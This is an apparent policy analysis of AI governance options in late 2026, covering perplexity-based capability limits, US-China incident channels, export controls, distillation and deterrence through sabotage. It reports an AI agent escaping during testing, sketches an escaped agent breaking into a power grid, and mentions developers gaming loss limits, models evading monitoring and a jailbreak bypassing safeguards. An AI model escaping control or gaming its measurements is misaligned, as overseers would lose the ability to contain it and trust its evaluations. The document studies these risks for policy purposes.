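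loss = (ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.386

perplexity = *e*<sup>1.386</sup> = 4

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model, which gave each correct fragment a probability of 1/2, would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.693. Lower scores are better, so a capability limit would forbid developers from going below a certain score.

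OpenAI runs the test on its own unpublished computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 on this code. By the time the loss reached about 0.76, models had begun to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in this score have accompanied large differences in what models can do.

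Cotra and Denain estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A further fall of 0.05 would take more than two years at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one. A pacing agreement could aim to bring developers back towards the old rate without stopping them.

Unlike the ceiling on operations in the MIRI treaty, a limit on perplexity would not weaken as pretraining methods improved, because it applies to the result of training. The weakness of operation counts is already visible. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that perplexity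 has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Altman and Brockman endorsed the measure in their post of 30 November. They proposed that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability should loosen as safety methods improve, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set that limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

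### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea and published the company's own loss figures, but argued that perplexity is not enough by itself. He names three drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

The measure doesn't capture anything a model learns in post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

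Companies could also game a limit based on a model's loss. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model trained never to produce the letter Z would assign it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite. The model could pass any limit and still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in method.

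Finally, Kaplan worries that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. If he is right, a badly designed slowdown could make AI less safe. The same concern applies to Anthropic's own six-week delay, because a company that postpones pretraining can still give existing models more reinforcement learning.

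Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests that a limit on perplexity could roughly halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their overall ability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies, especially if a limit made them put all their effort into post-training.

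Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual dangers but harder to predict before training. Kaplan also notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so the published scores are not comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test. They support even a simple perplexity limit as a first standard to improve on, provided an independent body judges compliance. Pachocki had acknowledged the gap in post-training and asked for other measurements too, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange may suggest.

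### Whether the leading companies would be protecting themselves

The people calling for a slowdown run the companies that are ahead. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. In June, Axios had already expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

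Which companies a slowdown would hurt most depends on the rule chosen. A fixed limit on ability would stop the leader first and let others catch up, and a waiting period that applies only to frontier models would also hurt the leader most. Expensive audits would be hardest on small newcomers, and any limit would help companies that already have customers and data centres. Altman and the SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk both reacted favourably to Amodei's essay, which suggests that it doesn't serve only Anthropic, although all three might gain from keeping others out. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

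The companies' motives matter less if someone else writes and enforces the rules. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and the pacing itself. This partly answers Karpf's objection, but the leading companies would still be advising on rules for their own industry.

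### Triggers that nobody pulls

A company can easily promise to slow down "if necessary" and then put it off, because each new model is only a little more capable than the last, the company has already paid for it, and the evidence of danger will usually be open to dispute. Altman and Brockman's proposal has this weakness as long as it lacks a numerical limit and someone to enforce it.

OpenAI's September pause is some evidence against the objection, since the company did stop after an agent escaped. But an escape is an unusually clear warning. If developers gradually lose the ability to understand what their models are doing, they might never get one that clear. This favours limits set in advance, even crude ones, over a general promise to react.

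### What one company or one country can achieve

If one company slows down and its rivals do not, it loses customers and influence while the frontier advances almost as fast as before. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do. Amodei answers that responsible practices spread, because good researchers prefer to work at companies that have them and other companies then copy those practices. That may work for safety testing, which is fairly cheap, but the argument is less convincing for delays, which give rivals a direct advantage.

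The same problem arises between countries. If all American developers slowed down and Chinese developers did not, the Americans could delay the frontier only by the length of their lead, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about six months. After that, Chinese companies would set the pace. Chinese progress might also slow, since Chinese developers learn from American models, but the total delay would probably still be shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

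A longer slowdown would therefore need the agreement of both China and an American government that has so far refused to pause. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he says the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead. Chinese officials could see this as a request to slow down while they are behind and short of chips. They would need some other reason to accept, such as a shared fear of losing control of AI or a promise of better access to the technology.

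## The case for narrow agreements on incidents, misuse and military use

A slowdown would require both the United States and China to give something up, and each would have to trust the other to do its share. Supporters of narrow agreements would start with measures that help both countries even while they compete, and that either side could ignore without doing much damage.

Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for narrow agreements between China and the United States in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao thinks misuse by non-state groups, which threatens both governments, offers the best opening. The two countries could also compare how they test models and warn each other when advanced systems malfunction. Talks on protecting children and on lost jobs might be easier still, since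 these topics are the least politically sensitive. Xiao expects these steps to keep the rivalry from causing crises that neither side wants, but not to end it.

Xiao cites the July breach of Hugging Face, which defenders reportedly contained with help from an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Z.ai, as evidence that countries need each other. The example is weaker than it looks because anyone could download the model without the agreement of Chinese officials.

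Each government's existing fears are better evidence of a common interest. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects specialists' views on the May 2026 summit. In it, Lizzi Lee describes Beijing's reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company released only to a limited group. Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American firms would build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. Paul Triolo, another contributor, calls for "guardrails, crisis channels, and defensive cooperation", and suggests that Washington consider letting China benefit from the defensive uses of advanced models.

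People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate the chance of progress on 12 possible topics for official talks. The seven former US officials among them gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other six, who take part in unofficial talks on AI safety, were more optimistic about almost every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had seen many earlier dialogues collapse.

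### How an incident channel would work

Washington and Beijing have not published rules for the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had already outlined a possible design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

**What triggers a warning.** Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The theft of a frontier model's files would probably qualify, but a slow decline in a model's reliability would not. Elmgren and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. But in the first hours, when a warning would be most useful, nobody may know whether an event is hostile. Gomez and Machado, in *When should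 an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that a threshold works only if the people applying it have the data to tell whether an event has crossed it.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department send incident reports for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body. The Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Both pairs are civilian, because governments often cut military contacts first when relations worsen. Companies will usually learn of an incident before officials do, so the channel also depends on domestic reporting rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency, which would help correct their safety procedures.

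A message about an AI incident would contain technical facts, with no accusations or intelligence. A useful one would probably cover what the system did, when it started, which networks it reached, whether it is still running and how to stop it. The two sides could agree on a template in advance to avoid arguing over vocabulary during an emergency.

The channel would be voluntary, so a government that received a message would have no enforceable duty to act on it. In practice, its officials would need to acknowledge the message, pass it to whoever runs the affected systems and report what they find. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes adding regular meetings where the two sides would agree on definitions, exchange information and review past incidents.

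Existing lines are a poor substitute. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries need 48 hours' notice, and the people on them are not AI specialists. But a new line would not by itself connect the right people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who understand frontier models are not the ones who can commit their governments. Xiao sees the same gap and would therefore start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

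### An intrusion into a power grid

Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing at an American company and breaks into the control network of a Chinese power company. Nobody ordered the attack, and so far it has not caused a power outage.

| Stage | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Chinese engineers find an intruder operating from an American data centre; the developer notices the escape hours later | The same, but the developer immediately tells its own government |
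| First contact | American officials try the embassy, or request a military call | The State Department sends a written notice with the agent's network addresses, methods and time of escape |
| Containment | Chinese engineers do not know what the intruder wants or whether it has copied itself | The developer shuts the agent down, while Chinese engineers block the addresses and look for copies |
| Judgement | Leaders in Beijing have to guess at American intentions, and may retaliate | They can compare the notice with what their engineers see |
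| Afterwards | Each government keeps its own version of events | Specialists from both sides go through the logs |

Beijing would have good reason to suspect an attack, since states do break into each other's infrastructure, and an attacker could send a false notice as cover. How much a notice should reassure Chinese officials depends on how often they think that would happen. Say they start with a 10% chance that the intrusion is an accident. They expect Washington to send a notice in 80% of real accidents, and a false one in 5% of deliberate attacks. Once a notice arrives, the chance of an accident becomes

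(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

If no notice arrives, it becomes

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two points. First, a notice would leave considerable doubt, so it should include details that Chinese engineers can check, such as network addresses whose traffic stops when the developer says it has stopped the agent. Second, if the company missed the escape or hid it, no notice would arrive, and Beijing would have more reason to suspect an attack than if there were no channel. Rules that make companies report quickly are therefore as important as the channel itself.

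### Testing methods and non-state misuse

Evaluators could exchange methods for testing whether a model is dangerous, without having to reveal what their tests found. For example, they could compare ways of drawing out a model's full abilities or of checking that a sandbox isolates an agent. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

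Even narrow cooperation has limits. Asia Society notes that the American benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities is classified because its thresholds could reveal what US hackers can do. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model without access to it, and officials in Washington may hear that as a request for American technology. The two countries also lack matching institutions, since CAISI is a US government agency, while its nearest Chinese equivalent is a network of institutes that does no testing under its own name.

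An agreement on biological, nuclear and radiological misuse looks more promising than one on cyber misuse. According to Asia Society, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 for the risk that they could help spread nuclear weapons. It also helped the company build software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and other American developers are learning the method. China's AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among the risks of AI. Officials could compare such safeguards, agree on tests that developers should run before releasing a model, and share warnings about groups that try to get round the safeguards.

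Misuse is harder to prevent with open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can monitor users and block dangerous requests, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Serious cooperation on misuse would therefore have to address which models developers may release. Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, so talks on misuse, which seem to need little trust, could quickly become an argument about China's AI industry.

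On cyberattacks, Xiao proposes that the two governments name protected categories of infrastructure and consider voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled operations that both regard as unacceptable. A 2015 agreement between the United States and China is a discouraging precedent. Each promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping its own companies, but Kimmel calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A list of forbidden targets would avoid that problem, because hacking a hospital would break the rule whatever the purpose, but it would not stop a government from doing so secretly and denying it.

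Fixing open-source software, one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials thought feasible, requires less. Companies in both countries depend on much of the same code. An American developer could use its strongest model to find flaws and publish the repairs, and Chinese users would benefit without access to the model. But a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it in more danger than before.

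### Human decisions and protected nuclear systems

Promises about military use cover the most dangerous decisions. The United States and China first agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from Xiao's centre, Sun Chenghao proposes asking other nuclear powers to join the agreement and extending the principle to other strategic weapons.

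Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and notes that AI may also bring benefits there. Sun instead wants experts to break each system into steps and look for red lines that both countries could accept. AI that helps maintain a communications network, for example, carries less risk than AI that tells a president whether missiles are on their way. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists other recent proposals, including a red line against AI-enabled attacks on nuclear systems and human control over major cyberattacks.

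A human decision may be a weak safeguard if AI has already shaped what the person believes. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present systems could speed up a crisis, flood leaders with information and magnify ordinary errors of judgement. To be meaningful, a rule requiring a human decision would have to give the person enough time, a source of information other than the AI, and real freedom to refuse.

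Outsiders could hardly check whether a country was keeping a promise to leave people in control of its nuclear weapons. But leaders have their own reasons to keep that control, so the promise needs less checking than one that puts a country at a disadvantage. That may be why Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says there is more room for agreement on nuclear uses of AI than on other AI questions. Promises about conventional weapons would be harder to keep, because a military that lets machines decide may react faster than one that waits for people.

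Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* favours rules of conduct for drones and uncrewed ships, modelled on those that governments agreed for earlier new weapons. The rules would cover how the machines behave when they meet, but would not limit their numbers.

### What earlier crisis channels achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The hotline that opened the next year used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages left a record, reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour by exchanging passages of literature and other harmless texts.

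The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use in the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. An AI incident channel would similarly let one government explain something the other can see and might misread. In 1971 the two governments went further and promised to notify each other immediately of any nuclear accident that could lead to a detonation.

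The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other, sometimes so closely that they collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of ships in formation, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side, and to signal their intentions. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less common. The rules could prevent accidents, but they could not prevent collisions that a government wanted, as in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

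Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call on the Defense Telephone Link, but Kimmel reports that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talking.

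Chinese leaders did not want to talk, so better equipment would not have helped. They may have been angry, undecided about their own position, or using silence as a protest. Some Chinese strategists also distrust crisis lines in principle, because they think having a way to defuse crises encourages the United States to operate close to China's coast. A written technical notice might work better than a leader's phone call because, like Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, it can be useful even if nobody replies.

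Godek and Elmgren conclude that US-China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. Their model is the maritime safety talks between the two militaries, which began in 1998. Even those talks stopped in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

### Whether small steps lead to limits or replace them

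The main criticism is that none of these measures slows AI development. Both countries could warn each other promptly about every accident and still race to build systems that nobody can control. Worse, leaders could present a hotline as proof that they had dealt with AI's risks. Kimmel acknowledges that both governments may want talks mainly to have something to announce, or to delay binding rules. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the talks should also cover a slowdown.

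Some supporters of narrow agreements like them because they limit nothing. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* backs crisis channels but warns against letting the talks drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. It points out that the naval arms treaty of 1922 and the ban on biological weapons also began with talks.

Supporters of limits reply that small agreements make limits easier to reach later, and Scher and colleagues include such agreements in their gradual path to a halt. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments also tell each other where their large AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. This would build trust and help each side judge when restraint has become urgent.

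Cold War history only partly supports this reply. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came in the same summer as the hotline, but leaders signed it before the line opened, and the Cuban crisis had given them reason to want both. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came out of talks on limiting missiles that were already under way. The first missile limits came one day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but had been negotiated separately for more than two years. A better example is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, which Al-Sayed (2026) discusses in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*. The centers later carried many of the notices that arms treaties required, which made the treaties' limits easier to carry out but did not make governments want them.

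Timing also supports the critics' case. Nine years passed between the hotline and the first limits on long-range missiles, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile more than tripled in that time. If people could lose control of AI within a few years, a similar delay would be too long.

The narrow measures also differ in how much they would help with later limits. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons may prevent a disaster, but it would give inspectors no information about frontier training. An incident channel would at least give the two governments shared definitions and officials who know each other. Exchanging the locations of data centres would help most, since inspectors would know where to look. Both militaries would also find this measure the hardest to accept, since an enemy could use the same list to choose bombing targets.

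## The case for keeping the lead or relying on deterrence

Many American officials and strategists think it is unrealistic to expect countries to trust a rival with the locations of their data centres. Some of them want the United States and its allies to stay so far ahead in AI that they do not depend on China's cooperation. Others expect countries to hold back for fear that a rival could sabotage their projects before they produced superintelligence.

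### Why Washington wants to stay ahead

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some guardrails were possible, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about AI. According to Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), Trump and his allies regard such concerns as overblown or self-serving.

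Bessent, who presented Chinese officials with the American proposal for an incident channel, also gives priority to staying ahead of China. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

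These remarks rank the dangers without explaining the ranking. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a much fuller argument, even though the company's chief executive wants a slowdown. The policy paper contrasts two futures, one with a commanding American lead and one with China close behind.

### The argument for a lead, step by step

People who make this case start from the belief that China would not join a pause, or would cheat on one. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) cites industrial espionage and chip smuggling as reasons to doubt that China would keep its promises, and expects no "grand bargains". Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage.

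Smuggling is weak evidence about whether China would keep a promise made in its own interest and under inspection, because Chinese firms that evade export controls are breaking American rules that Beijing never accepted. China's short-lived 2015 promise on commercial hacking is more relevant, although it came with no inspections.

Anthropic worries about what China's government would do with a lead in AI. It argues that authoritarian rule has always needed many people to watch and punish others, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also worries about the military balance. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, Beijing would have had first use of a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

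But a lead does not prevent misuse of the leader's own products. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to target about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work. The company's head of national security described the campaign to a Senate subcommittee that December (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

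Supporters also argue that a lead buys time for safety. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

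Finally, supporters of keeping the lead think chips give the United States a way to do it. China has excellent researchers, and in 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than ten times what the United States added. Chhabra told the senators that China meaningfully lags only in compute, and that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the biggest factor Washington can control.

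American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026. Anthropic believes that tighter controls could extend this to between 12 and 24 months, and cites an estimate that the United States would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A rough check makes the claim plausible. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer with one-eleventh of the compute could match a current American model after

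ln(11) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.2 years

Growth in China's own chip supply would shorten the delay, and so would distillation.

An American lead over China improves safety only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. American companies also compete with one another, so even with a two-year national lead, each would still face pressure from the others. Trump's opposition to a slowdown suggests that his administration would use the lead to get further ahead.

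### How Anthropic combines the lead with pacing

In a report of 4 June 2026, three weeks after *2028*, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. Under the conditions Goldstein quotes from the report, several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein points out that Anthropic never mentions China in this discussion.

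The two positions are consistent if developers use the lead to slow down. A two-year lead would let American developers do the year or two of safety work that Amodei wants even if China did not slow down. Anthropic also argues that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large, so export controls would come before any approach to Beijing.

Chinese officials object to the controls, and that order would give them more reason to suspect that a slowdown was meant to keep China behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, though it gave up some revenue in September 2025 by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies worldwide.

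### Export controls in early December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, but in January 2026 it relaxed its policy on chips of the H200 class. Officials had refused licences to sell these chips to China by default, and now decide case by case, according to the Federal Register (2026). Chhabra had urged officials in December 2025 to resist such sales.

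Other changes closed gaps in export controls. Under guidance from May, Chinese companies' subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). But Chinese companies could still rent access to chips abroad, because export law covered the sale of chips and not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance, two Chinese technology giants, were reportedly training their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote use (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*).

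The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gets at renting through the chips themselves. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

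12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of full speed for 100 days would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3 needed in 2024. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take the same chips more than ten years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute for modest projects, but not for frontier training at one site. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among connected buildings, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

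Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It abolished a control on exporting the files of advanced models, which the Biden administration had announced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

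The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The Treasury thus helped tighten the controls while its secretary, Bessent, was preparing talks with China. A few days before the rule's release, Bessent had said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026) reports that Washington had already kept chip controls out of the September talks on incident alerts.

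### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls do not stop a company from training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models on a large scale and train their own models on them. It calls this industrial espionage. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, the White House has published a memo on it, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill against it.

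Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is about permission. Using false identities to get round a ban clearly breaks a company's terms of service, but it is less clear whether it breaks the law, and Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that it is illegal. American developers have themselves trained on books and websites without asking the owners, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. That history weakens the accusation of theft more than the security argument, because a government worried about Chinese military AI has reason to stop distillation whoever owns the outputs.

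Nobody outside the companies can measure how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Anthropic quotes an article in Chinese state-owned media that calls it a "back door" for the country's developers, but Anthropic also says those developers need a minimum amount of compute to do it well. If so, chip controls would limit distillation too. A developer could also protect itself by keeping its best models private, but this would conflict with Anthropic's goal of spreading American AI around the world before cheaper Chinese systems take the market.

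### Whether the controls slow China or push it to self-sufficiency

Production figures support the case for export controls. An analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at top Chinese AI companies say that a shortage of computing power is one of their main constraints, and they blame the controls for it. Their statements are stronger evidence than those of American officials because the executives have little reason to make US policy look effective.

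Chinese companies have also found ways round the rules. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, criticises the early controls for underestimating what developers could do by using many weaker chips together. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories to less dense, less advanced chips of 14 or 16 nanometres.

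The self-sufficiency argument is that American sales once made it less urgent for China to develop its own technology. CSIS's *Export Controls* accepts that this is partly true. If so, cutting off the supply gives Chinese engineers a guaranteed market and their government a reason to fund their work. Anthropic replies that Beijing's largest chip programmes began years before the controls and still have not closed the gap.

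The export controls may have strengthened China's push for chip independence, but events since January 2026 suggest that relaxing them would not end it. In May, months after Washington opened the way to H200 sales, Nvidia was still seeking Beijing's approval for them, according to Harding. Chinese officials were apparently willing to go without some compute to protect the domestic industry.

The controls seem to be slowing Chinese AI development in the near term, but by less than the chip figures imply, since Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. The November rule will test that explanation, because Chinese developers should fall further behind if rented chips were keeping them close. Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would come later, so the controls look best to people who expect the decisive advances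 within a few years. They look worse to anyone planning for a treaty in the 2030s, because inspectors would find it harder to track the world's AI chips if China had an independent chip industry.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that deterrence could restrain the development of superintelligence. They expected any great power to act against a rival that was building it. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that overcame even nuclear deterrence, and others would not trust its promises of peaceful use. Rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. The three called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

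States would target AI projects' training runs and, in the extreme, the data centres behind them. They would start with covert disruption, move to open cyberattacks and keep physical attack as a last resort. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. Such a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one or end in loss of control, so even a country's allies would have reason to fear it.

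MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack because they would be destroyed in return. But MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and the threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the attack. Each side should hold back because it expects to lose its project before finishing it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the result as a mutual slowdown rather than a race.

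To keep the standoff stable, states would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities, open them to some outside scrutiny and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival would suspect preparations for a bid for dominance.

### Whether the threat would hold anyone back

An obvious weakness is that a government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues made this objection. Suppose a government values success at 20 times the cost of the project and sees a 90% chance that rivals would ruin it. Its expected return is

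0.1 × 20 = 2 times the cost

It would go ahead, and only a chance of sabotage above 95% would deter it. Now suppose that the conflict would also do the government other damage, worth five times the cost of the project, whenever sabotage occurred:

0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 times the cost

On these invented numbers, deterrence comes mostly from fear of what would follow the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar argument in reply to Rehman and colleagues. They say that rivals would escalate step by step, and that a determined government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. They add that the threat would be useful even if it only steered developers away from the riskiest methods. But the more MAIM relies on escalation, the more harm its failure would do.

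Critics also complain that the red lines are unclear. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI treaty, argued that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months to years, and that deterrence can work despite some vagueness. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid.

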